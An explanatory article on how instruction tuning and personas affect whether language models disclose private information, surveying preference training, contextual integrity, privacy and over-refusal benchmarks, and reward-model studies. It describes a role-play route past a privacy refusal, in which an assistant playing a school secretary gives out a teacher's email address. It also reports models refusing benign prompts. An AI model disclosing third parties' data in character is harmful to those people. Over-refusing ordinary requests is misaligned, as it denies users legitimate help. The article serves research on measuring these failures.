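# Helpfulness, Harmlessness and Privacy: How Instruction Tuning and Personas Can Override a Model's Privacy Protections

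## Background: instruction tuning, private information and personas

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers requests. Developers use it to make the model do what people ask, but also decline some requests, including many for other people's private information. These aims can conflict. Giving the model a persona, meaning a character, profession or identity to speak as, can make it more likely to disclose private information.

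In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant for the private email address of a teacher named Ruth Calder. The assistant declines and suggests contacting her school. The user then asks it to play a school secretary in a story, and a few turns later asks the secretary for the address. The assistant gives it in character. The story does not change Calder's situation, and the same user receives her address.

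### How developers train an assistant

Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, including books, encyclopaedias and web pages. The network learns grammar, facts and writing styles, along with some of the personal details in the text. It does not learn a consistent way of responding to requests. A pretrained model may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text.

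Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of conversations that pair each request with a good answer. If some of those answers are polite refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests politely.

Preference training then works from comparisons between answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with an early assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and chose between them. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which they call a preference model, to score answers. In the usual formula, if two answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so equal scores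 mean even odds. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The researchers repeated the cycle roughly weekly, using new comparisons of the newest model's answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as a reference.

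Developers vary this sequence. Bai and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from the same period, had supervised fine-tuning but, as Bai and colleagues point out, no harmlessness training. A model can therefore go through instruction tuning without being deliberately trained to refuse requests. People also don't have to supply every judgement. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written statement of principles to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

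A privacy refusal produced by these methods is a learned tendency, and nothing else prevents the model from revealing the information. If the model memorised Calder's address from the pretraining text, later training may make the model much less likely to print the address while leaving it in the weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the absent third party

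Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked for. Harmlessness is how well it avoids harm to the user or others, including breaches of privacy. Bai and colleagues deliberately let their crowdworkers interpret both words, and collected separate data for each. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with ordinary text-based work and picked the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the *worse* response. How much a model learns about privacy from such data presumably depends on how many workers asked for somebody's personal details. The rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict during training.

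*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the statement of principles that Anthropic uses in training, is unusually explicit about whom the model should help. Helpfulness is normally towards "principals", the people whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. These include operators (the businesses that build products on the model) and users. The model should also weigh the interests of other people, such as third parties in a conversation, but it does not take instructions from them.

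Ruth Calder is not in the conversation, so she cannot object to the request or correct a false story about why the user needs her address. If a stranger starts writing to her at night, the assistant will probably never receive that information. The user gets the whole benefit of an answer, while Calder bears most of the risk. Refusing therefore counts as harmlessness towards a third party, unlike a refusal meant to protect the user, who can at least argue back.

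OpenAI describes a similar tension in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help harming another person, where maximising helpfulness would conflict with minimising harm. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new text as built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the stated purpose of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on the exposure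 of private personal information and less on physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is a bad one.

These documents set out what the companies intend. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it, and they also insist that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". A parent who asks for the work address printed on the school's website should get it. Declining would be over-refusal, which means refusing an acceptable request. A model that refused every question containing a person's name would leak very little, but it would be of little use for everyday tasks that involve other people.

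### Three sources of private information

An assistant could have come by Calder's address in several ways, and the differences matter for what any experiment on privacy can show.

The address may be memorised data, which the model reproduces from its training text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, highlights two threats. In training data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce text it was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, which can itself reveal private information if, for example, the set consists of patients at one clinic. According to the survey, these risks arise in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining.

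In-context data is personal information in the model's input. The user may have uploaded a staff list with Calder's address on it, a search tool may have returned a page about her, or the assistant may have stored a note from an earlier conversation. The model already has the address, so nobody has to extract it from the weights. The question is whether the model passes it on. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, study leaks of this sort from private documents, records of an assistant's tool use, and persistent memory. They treat these leaks as failures to judge what is appropriate in a situation, and distinguish them from the recovery of training data.

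In-context data can be quite obscure before a model finds it. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows a case in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code, where an ordinary visitor would not see it. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

The user can also be the source of private information. An assistant playing a sympathetic friend might ask why the user has been sleeping badly, and learn about a diagnosis or a failing marriage. Refusal training does little to prevent this, because the model is asking the question and has no request to refuse. The user's answers may also be stored for a long time. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its retention of consumer conversations from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt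 out of training. Once a memory feature has stored something the user confided, it becomes in-context data for later conversations, where it can leak to somebody else.

Some cases fall between these sources. For example, a model may infer where somebody lives from the background of a photograph, even though nothing in its input states this. Mireshghallah and Li treat such inference as a separate type of incident.

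Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Leaks by AI agents from their context, inference about individuals and the gathering of scattered public facts together made up less than 8%. The evidence on memorised data is therefore older and much more extensive than the evidence on documents and stored memories, even though assistants now often handle these.

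### When is a disclosure a breach of privacy?

Calder's friends and her dentist have her address. To say that the assistant should withhold it from this user, we need an account of privacy in which the same information may be shared with some people but not others.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, originally to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where information is in plain view and older theories gave unsatisfying answers. It holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that follows the norms of the social context. It does not equate privacy with secrecy or with sharing as little as possible. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out five elements that a complete norm has to specify: the sender, the recipient,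 the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Consent is the most familiar transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, purchase and legal compulsion.

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) gives the standard medical example of a patient telling a doctor about their health at a check-up. The table shows this example alongside the Calder case.

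| Element | The check-up | The request for the email address |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The assistant, possibly speaking as a character |
| Recipient | A doctor | The user, whose role the assistant cannot check |
| Subject | The patient | Ruth Calder |
| Type of information | Medical data | A private email address |
| Transmission principle | For the purposes of the check-up | None stated, and no sign of Calder's consent |

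Changing any one element produces a different flow, which may break a norm. If the doctor passes the same medical facts to the patient's prospective employer, the information is no more sensitive than before, but it has gone to the wrong recipient. Nissenbaum objects to such a flow partly because patients who fear that their doctors will talk may lie to them or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own and defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning may support telling public health officials about a communicable disease against the patient's wishes.

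Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments in which people were sensitive to all five elements. She argues from them that a description that omits some elements is ambiguous, so different readers fill in the missing details differently. A bare request to a language model for an email address omits who is asking and on what terms. Researchers who mark every answer to such a request as a failure are making their own assumptions about both.

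*Position: Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) makes a related complaint, that many studies borrow the theory's name while measuring the leakage of "sensitive" data or compliance with a rule to share as little as possible. The complaint seems fair. A leakage rate is the share of test cases in which a model discloses information it should withhold, so its meaning depends on who decided what the model should withhold, and how. The theory itself is not quite settled either. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth element, how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded.

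### Four things called a persona

Researchers use "persona" loosely. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, sorts personas by content: demographic types such as "a mathematician", established characters such as Socrates or Hermione Granger, and profiles built from one individual's data. For privacy, it is more useful to sort them by who sets the role and whether the role applies to the model or the user.

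A company that deploys a model can set its persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation. A bank may give its assistant a name and a manner, and a games company may have it speak as a pirate. Chen and colleagues count even an instruction to be a helpful assistant as a role-playing instruction. By that definition, experiments that compare a model "with" and "without" a persona usually compare an added role with the default one.

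A user can also request a persona, as in the Calder case. This persona is also text in the model's input, but it should carry less authority. Newsroom America reports that under OpenAI's scheme, developers direct an application within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer. Some rules are meant to hold in any role. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona.

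Developers can also train a character into the weights, so that it persists whatever the prompt contains. Chen and colleagues describe doing this with further pretraining on text about the character, supervised fine-tuning on role-play conversations, or reinforcement learning. Claude's character is an example. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of training. Training a character can also affect behaviour well beyond what its developers intended. Askell and colleagues say that, in their experience, training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's picture of itself. They worry, for example, that a rigid rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions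 could generalise into a habit of self-protection. By the same logic, a character trained to be warm and forthcoming might become forthcoming with other people's details, even if its training data included nothing about such details.

The fourth use of "persona" is for a claimed role, an identity or authority that the user asserts and the model cannot check, such as being Calder's doctor or working in the school office. A claimed role concerns the user's identity, whereas the personas set by a company, requested by a user or trained into the weights concern the model's.

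In Nissenbaum's terms, a user who claims a role changes the recipient of the information. If the claim is true, the right answer may change too, because a school secretary can have good reason to want a teacher's address. An assistant that discloses information to a false secretary has been deceived about the facts, but one that discloses it while *playing* a secretary has no such excuse, because the role-play doesn't change who is reading. A company's persona is a partial exception. If a school deploys an assistant in its front office for logged-in staff, the role reflects a real change in who sends and receives the information. Many prompts combine claimed and played roles. For instance, if the model is told to play a doctor talking to a colleague, both the model and the user have been given roles, and a disclosure that follows could be due to either.

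## How leakage and the effect of a persona are measured

Suppose that the assistant, playing the school secretary, supplies an email address for Ruth Calder. To decide whether this is a leak, a researcher has to answer four questions:

- Did the model refuse?
- Did it give a value, such as an address, a date or a diagnosis?
- Was the value correct?
- Was it inappropriate to disclose it in that context?

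Refusal, leakage and expressed concern for privacy need separate measures, though studies often treat a result for one as a result for the others. A model that stops refusing has not necessarily leaked anything, because the address it gives may be made up. A model can also express concern for privacy and leak in the same answer. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the reasoning that ChatGPT wrote out before revealing secrets in test stories. In about half of these cases, the model acknowledged that privacy mattered and revealed the secret anyway. One answer stressed the trust that a woman had shown by confiding about her affair.

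*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts for testing over-refusal, has a separate category for partial refusals, which combine refusing with answering. It counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate. That makes sense for studying over-refusal, but such a compliance rate does not measure leakage, because it includes answers that are wrong.

The accuracy of the output matters most for memorised data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, asked three multilingual models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers, with prompts that named nobody. Fewer than 1% of the returned values were real. The output also included generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service", which can be correct without being anyone's private information. With in-context data, a researcher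 can check the answer against the document in the prompt, so the hard part is deciding whether the disclosure was appropriate.

### The persona effect

The persona effect is the leakage rate with a persona minus the leakage rate on the same requests without it:

persona effect = L(persona) − L(no persona)

L is the leakage rate, which includes a disclosure only if the value is correct and the context makes sharing it inappropriate. Both rates have to come from the same model and identical requests, or the difference may be due to something other than the persona.

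In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 100 requests for private email addresses. Asked directly, the model gives 5 addresses, all correct. With a persona, it gives 30, of which 12 are made up. Counting every address puts the persona effect at 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Only 18 of those 30 addresses are correct, so the effect on leakage is 18 − 5 = 13 points. In the other 12 cases, the model answered instead of refusing but didn't expose the people the researcher asked about. Those answers could still do harm, for instance if a made-up address belongs to a stranger.

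Even the 13-point increase is uncertain with only 100 requests. If the 5 requests that leak directly also leak in character, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 20 points. The increase is also a net figure, so 16 new leaks and 3 that disappear would give the same 13 points.

The choice of units affects how large the result looks. In the example, the leakage rate more than triples, from 5% to 18%, while the share of requests without a leak falls from 95% to 82%, a relative drop of about 14%. Goel and colleagues define "privacy collapse" using a similar difference, subtracting the leakage probability before fine-tuning from the probability after it. But they report their main results as relative changes in accuracy, so a reader has to convert them before comparing them with a persona effect in percentage points.

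### When a correct address is only a guess

A correct address isn't proof that the model memorised it. Many people have an address made up of their first and last names at a popular provider, and a model can guess such an address without ever having seen it. Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer a prompt already contains. They find the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target share, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation, and divide its length by the length of the target:

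cue = length of longest shared run ÷ length of target

For an email address, they calculate this separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com". They then average the two results, weighted by the length of each part.

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Ruth Calder is", and Calder's address is her full name run together, at Gmail. The prompt contains all ten letters of her name and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail", so the cue is (10 + 4)/15, or about 0.93. If the part of her address before the @ were instead eleven characters whose longest match with the prompt was a single letter, the cue would be (1 + 4)/16, or about 0.31.

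The three models had between 560 million and 13 billion parameters. Their training data was public, so Luo and colleagues could check what the models had seen. They worked in 32 languages. In one test, they gave each model the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded an email address in the training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the addresses. The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it didn't, and the success rate was close to zero when the cue was below 0.5. For phone numbers, the success rate was 0.23%, and the average cue was 0.85 for the numbers it reproduced and 0.18 for the rest. Many of the successful prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number.

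Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that gave a person's name and sometimes their phone number. With these prompts, the largest model got 172 email addresses right, a success rate of 0.06%. About four-fifths of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses.

The best evidence that these were guesses comes from a further 16,826 test cases with contact details that were not in the training data. At the same cue levels, the models succeeded at almost the same rate as on details they had seen. A rerun with GPT-J, an older English-language model, on the Enron company emails used in many earlier memorisation studies gave a similar result. The average cue was 0.77 for the addresses it reproduced and 0.55 for the rest, a smaller gap than in the original test.

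I would not conclude from this that assistants memorise almost no contact details.

Luo and colleagues tested only pretrained models without instruction tuning, and none were very large. Looking only at low-cue cases also excludes any name-based address that a model did memorise. Even if a model guesses Calder's address rather than recalling it, email sent to the correct address still reaches Calder.

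The distinction still matters for persona experiments. A role-play prompt that mentions someone's employer or shows a colleague's address contains more clues than a plain request. A persona may also make a model more willing to guess. In the invented example, some of the 18 correct addresses could be such guesses. A researcher can check this by putting the same clues in both prompts and including people whose addresses were never in the training data.

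### Controls for a persona experiment

Adding a persona also makes the prompt longer and brings in new subject matter, and either could change the answer. Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to a prompt sometimes turned a refusal into compliance. The comparison prompt should therefore contain neutral text of the same length as the persona.

Measuring the effect of a persona also requires testing more than one. A school secretary would normally have access to staff records and a pirate would not, so comparing them helps separate the effect of fiction from the effect of apparent authority.

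Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each request needs several attempts. If the chance of a leak on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, the chance over ten attempts is about 40%. If a researcher tries a request ten times with a persona but only once without it, and counts any leak, the persona would therefore appear to have a large effect even if it had none.

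The test also needs acceptable requests, such as the one for the work address on the school's website, to detect a model that refuses every request while in character. Evaluators should score the quality of the role-play too, because a low leakage rate is weak evidence about the persona's effect if the model drops the character and answers as its usual self.

### Benchmarks for inappropriate disclosure

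PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), CIMemories (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) and ConfAIde, from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, measure leaks of in-context data. XSTest and OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measure over-refusal. None of the five benchmarks was designed to compare answers with and without a persona, so researchers have to run the tests both ways to measure a persona's effect.

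| Benchmark | Test cases | Who decides the right behaviour | Who or what judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | 493 scenarios involving email, calendars and other tools | Human annotators, three per scenario | Mistral-7B, a small language model |
| CIMemories | 10 invented people, each with about 147 stored facts and 46 tasks | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| ConfAIde | Rating questions, 270 stories and 20 meeting transcripts | The researchers, with crowdworkers' judgements on all but the transcripts | Text matching, plus a Llama 2 model for the stories |
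| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | The researchers | The researchers, by hand |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 safe prompts and about 600 toxic ones | Three language models, by majority vote | Keyword matching, or GPT-4 for the harder and toxic prompts |

Each PrivacyLens scenario specifies all five elements of contextual integrity. In one, a user named John wants help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows that he has been talking to other companies about a new job. A GPT-4 agent has already used simulated tools to complete every step of each task except the last. The model under test then writes the final email or message, and this counts as a leak if the judge can infer any of the sensitive items from the text.

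Shao and colleagues also asked each model directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. GPT-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly but leaked information in 26% of the scenarios. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly but leaked in 38%. Asking a model about privacy is evidently a poor substitute for testing whether it leaks. The results of Goel and colleagues therefore call for some caution, because they scored PrivacyLens by how often a model chose the correct option.

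A low leakage rate can also come from unhelpful answers. With an added instruction to protect privacy, a small model called Zephyr-7B leaked in only 19% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the nine models. But among the actions that the judge rated as helpful, its rate was 35%, against 26% for GPT-4. The judge matched the human majority on 92% of leakage decisions, but agreement on helpfulness was only moderate, so the rates among helpful actions are less certain. Sharing is wrong in every scenario, so a model could answer every direct question correctly by always saying "no". The scenarios are deliberately risky and reflect norms in the United States, so these percentages do not estimate how often an assistant leaks in everyday use.

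CIMemories tests how a model uses stored memories, including facts that it *should* share. The model receives everything stored about a person and writes a message for a task, such as applying for a loan. To label the facts, the researchers prompted GPT-5 to judge them from three standpoints, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the labels that matched across all three. This leaves the clearer cases, though no person checked each label.

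The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model passes on. Violation@n is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once where it should not when it attempts every task n times. GPT-4o had a violation score of 15% over five attempts but a completeness of only 44%, while Qwen-3 32B had a violation score of 69% and a completeness of 58%. In one violation, a message to a benefits coordinator in human resources included the user's divorce case number.

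Violation@n measures the worst case and rises with the number of tasks and attempts. For GPT-5 it went from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts per task. The last figure is not the share of GPT-5's messages that leaked something. The judge counted a fact only if the message stated it explicitly and in full, whereas PrivacyLens counts anything a reader could infer, so the two benchmarks' percentages are not comparable. Results on the same benchmark can also be hard to reconcile. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a violation score of about 26% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, far below the 69% for the larger Qwen-3 32B. Differences in the models or the test set-up could explain the gap.

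ConfAIde has four tiers of increasing complexity. In the first two, models rate how sensitive a type of information is and how acceptable a particular flow of information would be. In the third, one character confides a secret to another, who later has a reason to tell a third person, and the model writes what the confidant should say. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 in the simplest tier, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the stories. ChatGPT answered only 4% of direct questions about whether the confidant could share the secret incorrectly, but in 93% of the stories it revealed the secret in at least one of ten attempts. Writing a character's line is a simple form of role-play, but these figures do not measure the effect of a persona because there is no matching request outside the story for comparison.

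In the fourth tier, the model summarises a meeting for everyone who attended, including a person who arrived after the others had discussed a secret about that person. The summary should leave out the secret but keep a public fact, such as a deadline. InstructGPT leaked the secret in 9% of its summaries but omitted the public fact in 64%. GPT-4 leaked the secret in 39% and omitted the public fact in 10%.

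Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues compare GPT-4's leakage rates of 39% for the summaries and 22% for the stories, but the 39% is an average, while the 22% counts any leak in ten attempts. Counted the same way as the stories, the summaries had a leakage rate of 80%.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts to resemble unsafe ones. Two of the ten types are privacy questions, one about public entities, such as the address of the White House, and the other about fictional characters. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of all the safe prompts but 52% of the privacy questions about fictional characters, including one about James Bond's social security number.

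They also compared their own judgements with automatic scoring. A program that searched for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI" gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe prompts, compared with 8.4% when partial and full refusals were counted by hand. The program wrongly classified one answer as a refusal when it began by expressing sympathy for the death of the user's hamster.

For personas, missed refusals are probably the more serious mistake. A model playing a pirate is unlikely to begin with "as an AI" when it declines to give out a shipmate's address, so keyword matching would miss the refusal and record a persona effect that came only from the change in wording.

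OR-Bench is much larger. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write harmful prompts in ten categories, including privacy, and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts. A panel of three models then removed any that still seemed harmful. The researchers estimate from the panel's error rates that up to about 2% of the remaining prompts are harmful. Among 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This result covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show how strong the trade-off is for privacy alone.

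OR-Bench also has a gap in its coverage of personas. Mixtral's early rewrites often just moved a harmful request into a film or a game, so Cui and colleagues instructed the model to avoid fictional framing. A model could therefore do well on OR-Bench and still refuse harmless requests during role-play.

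## Preference-training experiments: how rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Preference training may help explain the link Cui and colleagues found between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, because it usually gives each answer a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One score for two aims

For a pair of answers to a prompt p, let y⁺ be the one the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other. The standard loss for training a reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

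loss = −log σ(r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻))

averaged over all the pairs. Here r is the score, and σ is the formula given earlier for turning a difference between scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the labeller's choice gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model's weights to widen the gap in the other direction.

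The loss depends only on which answer the labeller chose. A labeller may prefer a refusal because it protects Ruth Calder or because the other answer was badly written, and the effect on the scores is the same.

A developer who wants to control the balance can train one reward model for helpfulness (H) and another for harmlessness (S), and add them with a weight:

R = H + λS

The table applies this to a request for Calder's private email address. All the scores are invented.

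| Answer | H | S | R at λ = 0.25 | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the address | 4 | −2 | **3.5** | 2 | −2 |
| Declines and suggests contacting her school | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | **4** | 8 |
| Declines without explanation | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | **9** |

Disclosure gets the highest reward when λ is below 0.5, the referral to the school when λ is between 0.5 and 2, and the bare refusal when λ is above 2. Only λ changes; the request and the scores for each answer stay the same.

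A persona could have a similar effect without any change in λ. Suppose the user has asked the assistant to play a school secretary. Disclosing the information in character would do more of what the user asked for, so disclosure might score 6 for helpfulness instead of 4. At λ = 0.75, the referral beats disclosure by 3.5 to 2.5 when the user asks directly, but loses by 3.5 to 4.5 in the role-play. The harm to Calder counts equally in both cases, and only the helpfulness score for disclosure changes. This illustrates only a possible mechanism, because none of the experiments in this section compared answers with and without a persona.

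Developers often train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the proportion of each in the training data acts as the weight in place of an explicit λ.

### Exaggerated refusals in an early assistant

At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The assistant's answers to prompts meant to provoke harm scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons, while its answers to ordinary requests scored well within the normal range and so probably still had room to improve.

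Bai and colleagues attribute this largely to their data. A model can score very well on harmlessness just by recognising a harmful request and writing something like "I can't answer that", which is easier than learning to be useful. The crowdworkers on the harmlessness task also picked the worse answer at each turn, so their conversations deteriorated, and the data contained no skilled replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with the request and perhaps talking the user out of it. In Calder's case, the assistant might explain why it won't give out her address and offer to help write a message to the school.

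Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers also planned to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst, although some workers in early versions of the experiment had got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply.

In other experiments, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse on the other kind than the roughly 50% they would have scored by guessing. A model trained only on helpfulness data learns to prefer the fuller answer, and still prefers it when the request is harmful.

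The conflict was much milder in large models. In one test, the researchers kept all the data but multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply a different standard to each.

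Their work on detecting unusual prompts gives this some support. They measured how far the 52-billion-parameter model's internal activity on a prompt was from its usual activity on helpfulness prompts. When they compared a harmlessness prompt with a helpfulness prompt, the harmlessness prompt was the more unusual one about 85% of the time. This rose to 94% when the detection method had ten harmful examples to learn from.

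Harmful privacy requests may be harder to tell apart from harmless ones. A request for help with a bank robbery is easy to recognise as harmful, but a request for Calder's address can have the same wording whether it comes from a stalker or a new colleague. A larger model also lacks the information about who is asking.

### Mixed training in 54 small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained new reward models on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. In their opening example, an email request, the model trained only on harmlessness data scored refusal above the informative answer, as though the request were a privacy violation. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the informative answer higher. The model trained on both kinds of data also scored the informative answer above refusal,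 but gave it a lower score than the helpfulness model did.

This is a single illustration, and the rest of the study covers helpfulness and harmlessness in general, with no separate results for privacy.

The 54 reward models came from six base models, each trained on helpful, harmless or mixed data, with three runs of each combination. The base models are small and belong to two families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest model that Bai and colleagues trained. In the tests below, the reward model has to give the better of two answers a higher score, so random scoring would be right 50% of the time.

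| Test | Better answer | Harmless data only | Helpful data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Full answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The models trained on one kind of data strongly preferred either refusing or answering, and largely did so whatever the request. The models trained on a mix were better at telling the cases apart. They usually preferred to refuse offensive requests, but on dangerous ones they preferred the harmful answer more often than not. It isn't clear whether a polite request for an address would be more like an offensive request or a dangerous one.

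To measure how much the mixed models had lost, Tanwar and Atanasova defined "behavioural retention". They took the cases that at least one of the two single-objective models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks.

These figures overstate the loss because they compare the mixed model with an ideal combination of two specialists, in which someone always knows which specialist to consult. Compared with the relevant specialist alone, the mixed models were mainly worse at harmlessness. On the 17 helpfulness tasks, they averaged about 50%, while the models trained only on helpfulness averaged about 51%. On the eight harmlessness tasks, they averaged about 61%, while the harmlessness models averaged about 71%.

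The loss from mixed training also varied between models. On held-out comparisons like those used in training, the largest SmolLM2 model scored about 1 percentage point below the average of its two specialists, while the smallest scored about 6 points below. This fits the earlier finding about size. But the largest GPT-2 model also lost about 6 points, more than the medium one, so size can't fully explain the variation.

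Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the 10% of neurons (individual units of the network) most active on helpfulness data and the 10% most active on harmlessness data. About half the neurons in the two sets belonged to both, compared with about 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. When they switched off these shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

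The shared neurons might have served both aims, for example by helping the model interpret the user's request. To test this, the researchers copied the neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness model and once from the harmlessness model. They scored the result +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that the two kinds of training used the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from the eight harmlessness tasks.

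The researchers also report that the neurons for one aim often suppress the other, because switching them off tended to improve performance on the opposing tasks. A simpler explanation for much of this is that switching off the neurons made the scores of good and bad answers more alike, which pushes a model's accuracy towards chance. In the harmlessness models, accuracy on dangerous requests fell from 96% to 72%, and accuracy on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6% to 33%. Both moved closer to 50%, as they would if the damage had just made the scores less informative.

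Tanwar and Atanasova did not train assistants with these reward models, so it is unknown how much private information such an assistant would disclose.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

A fixed weight on harm, λ, can be too low early in training, when a model gives many harmful answers, and too high later, when it gives few. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm and a weight that adjusts automatically during training.

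Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, C, which gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

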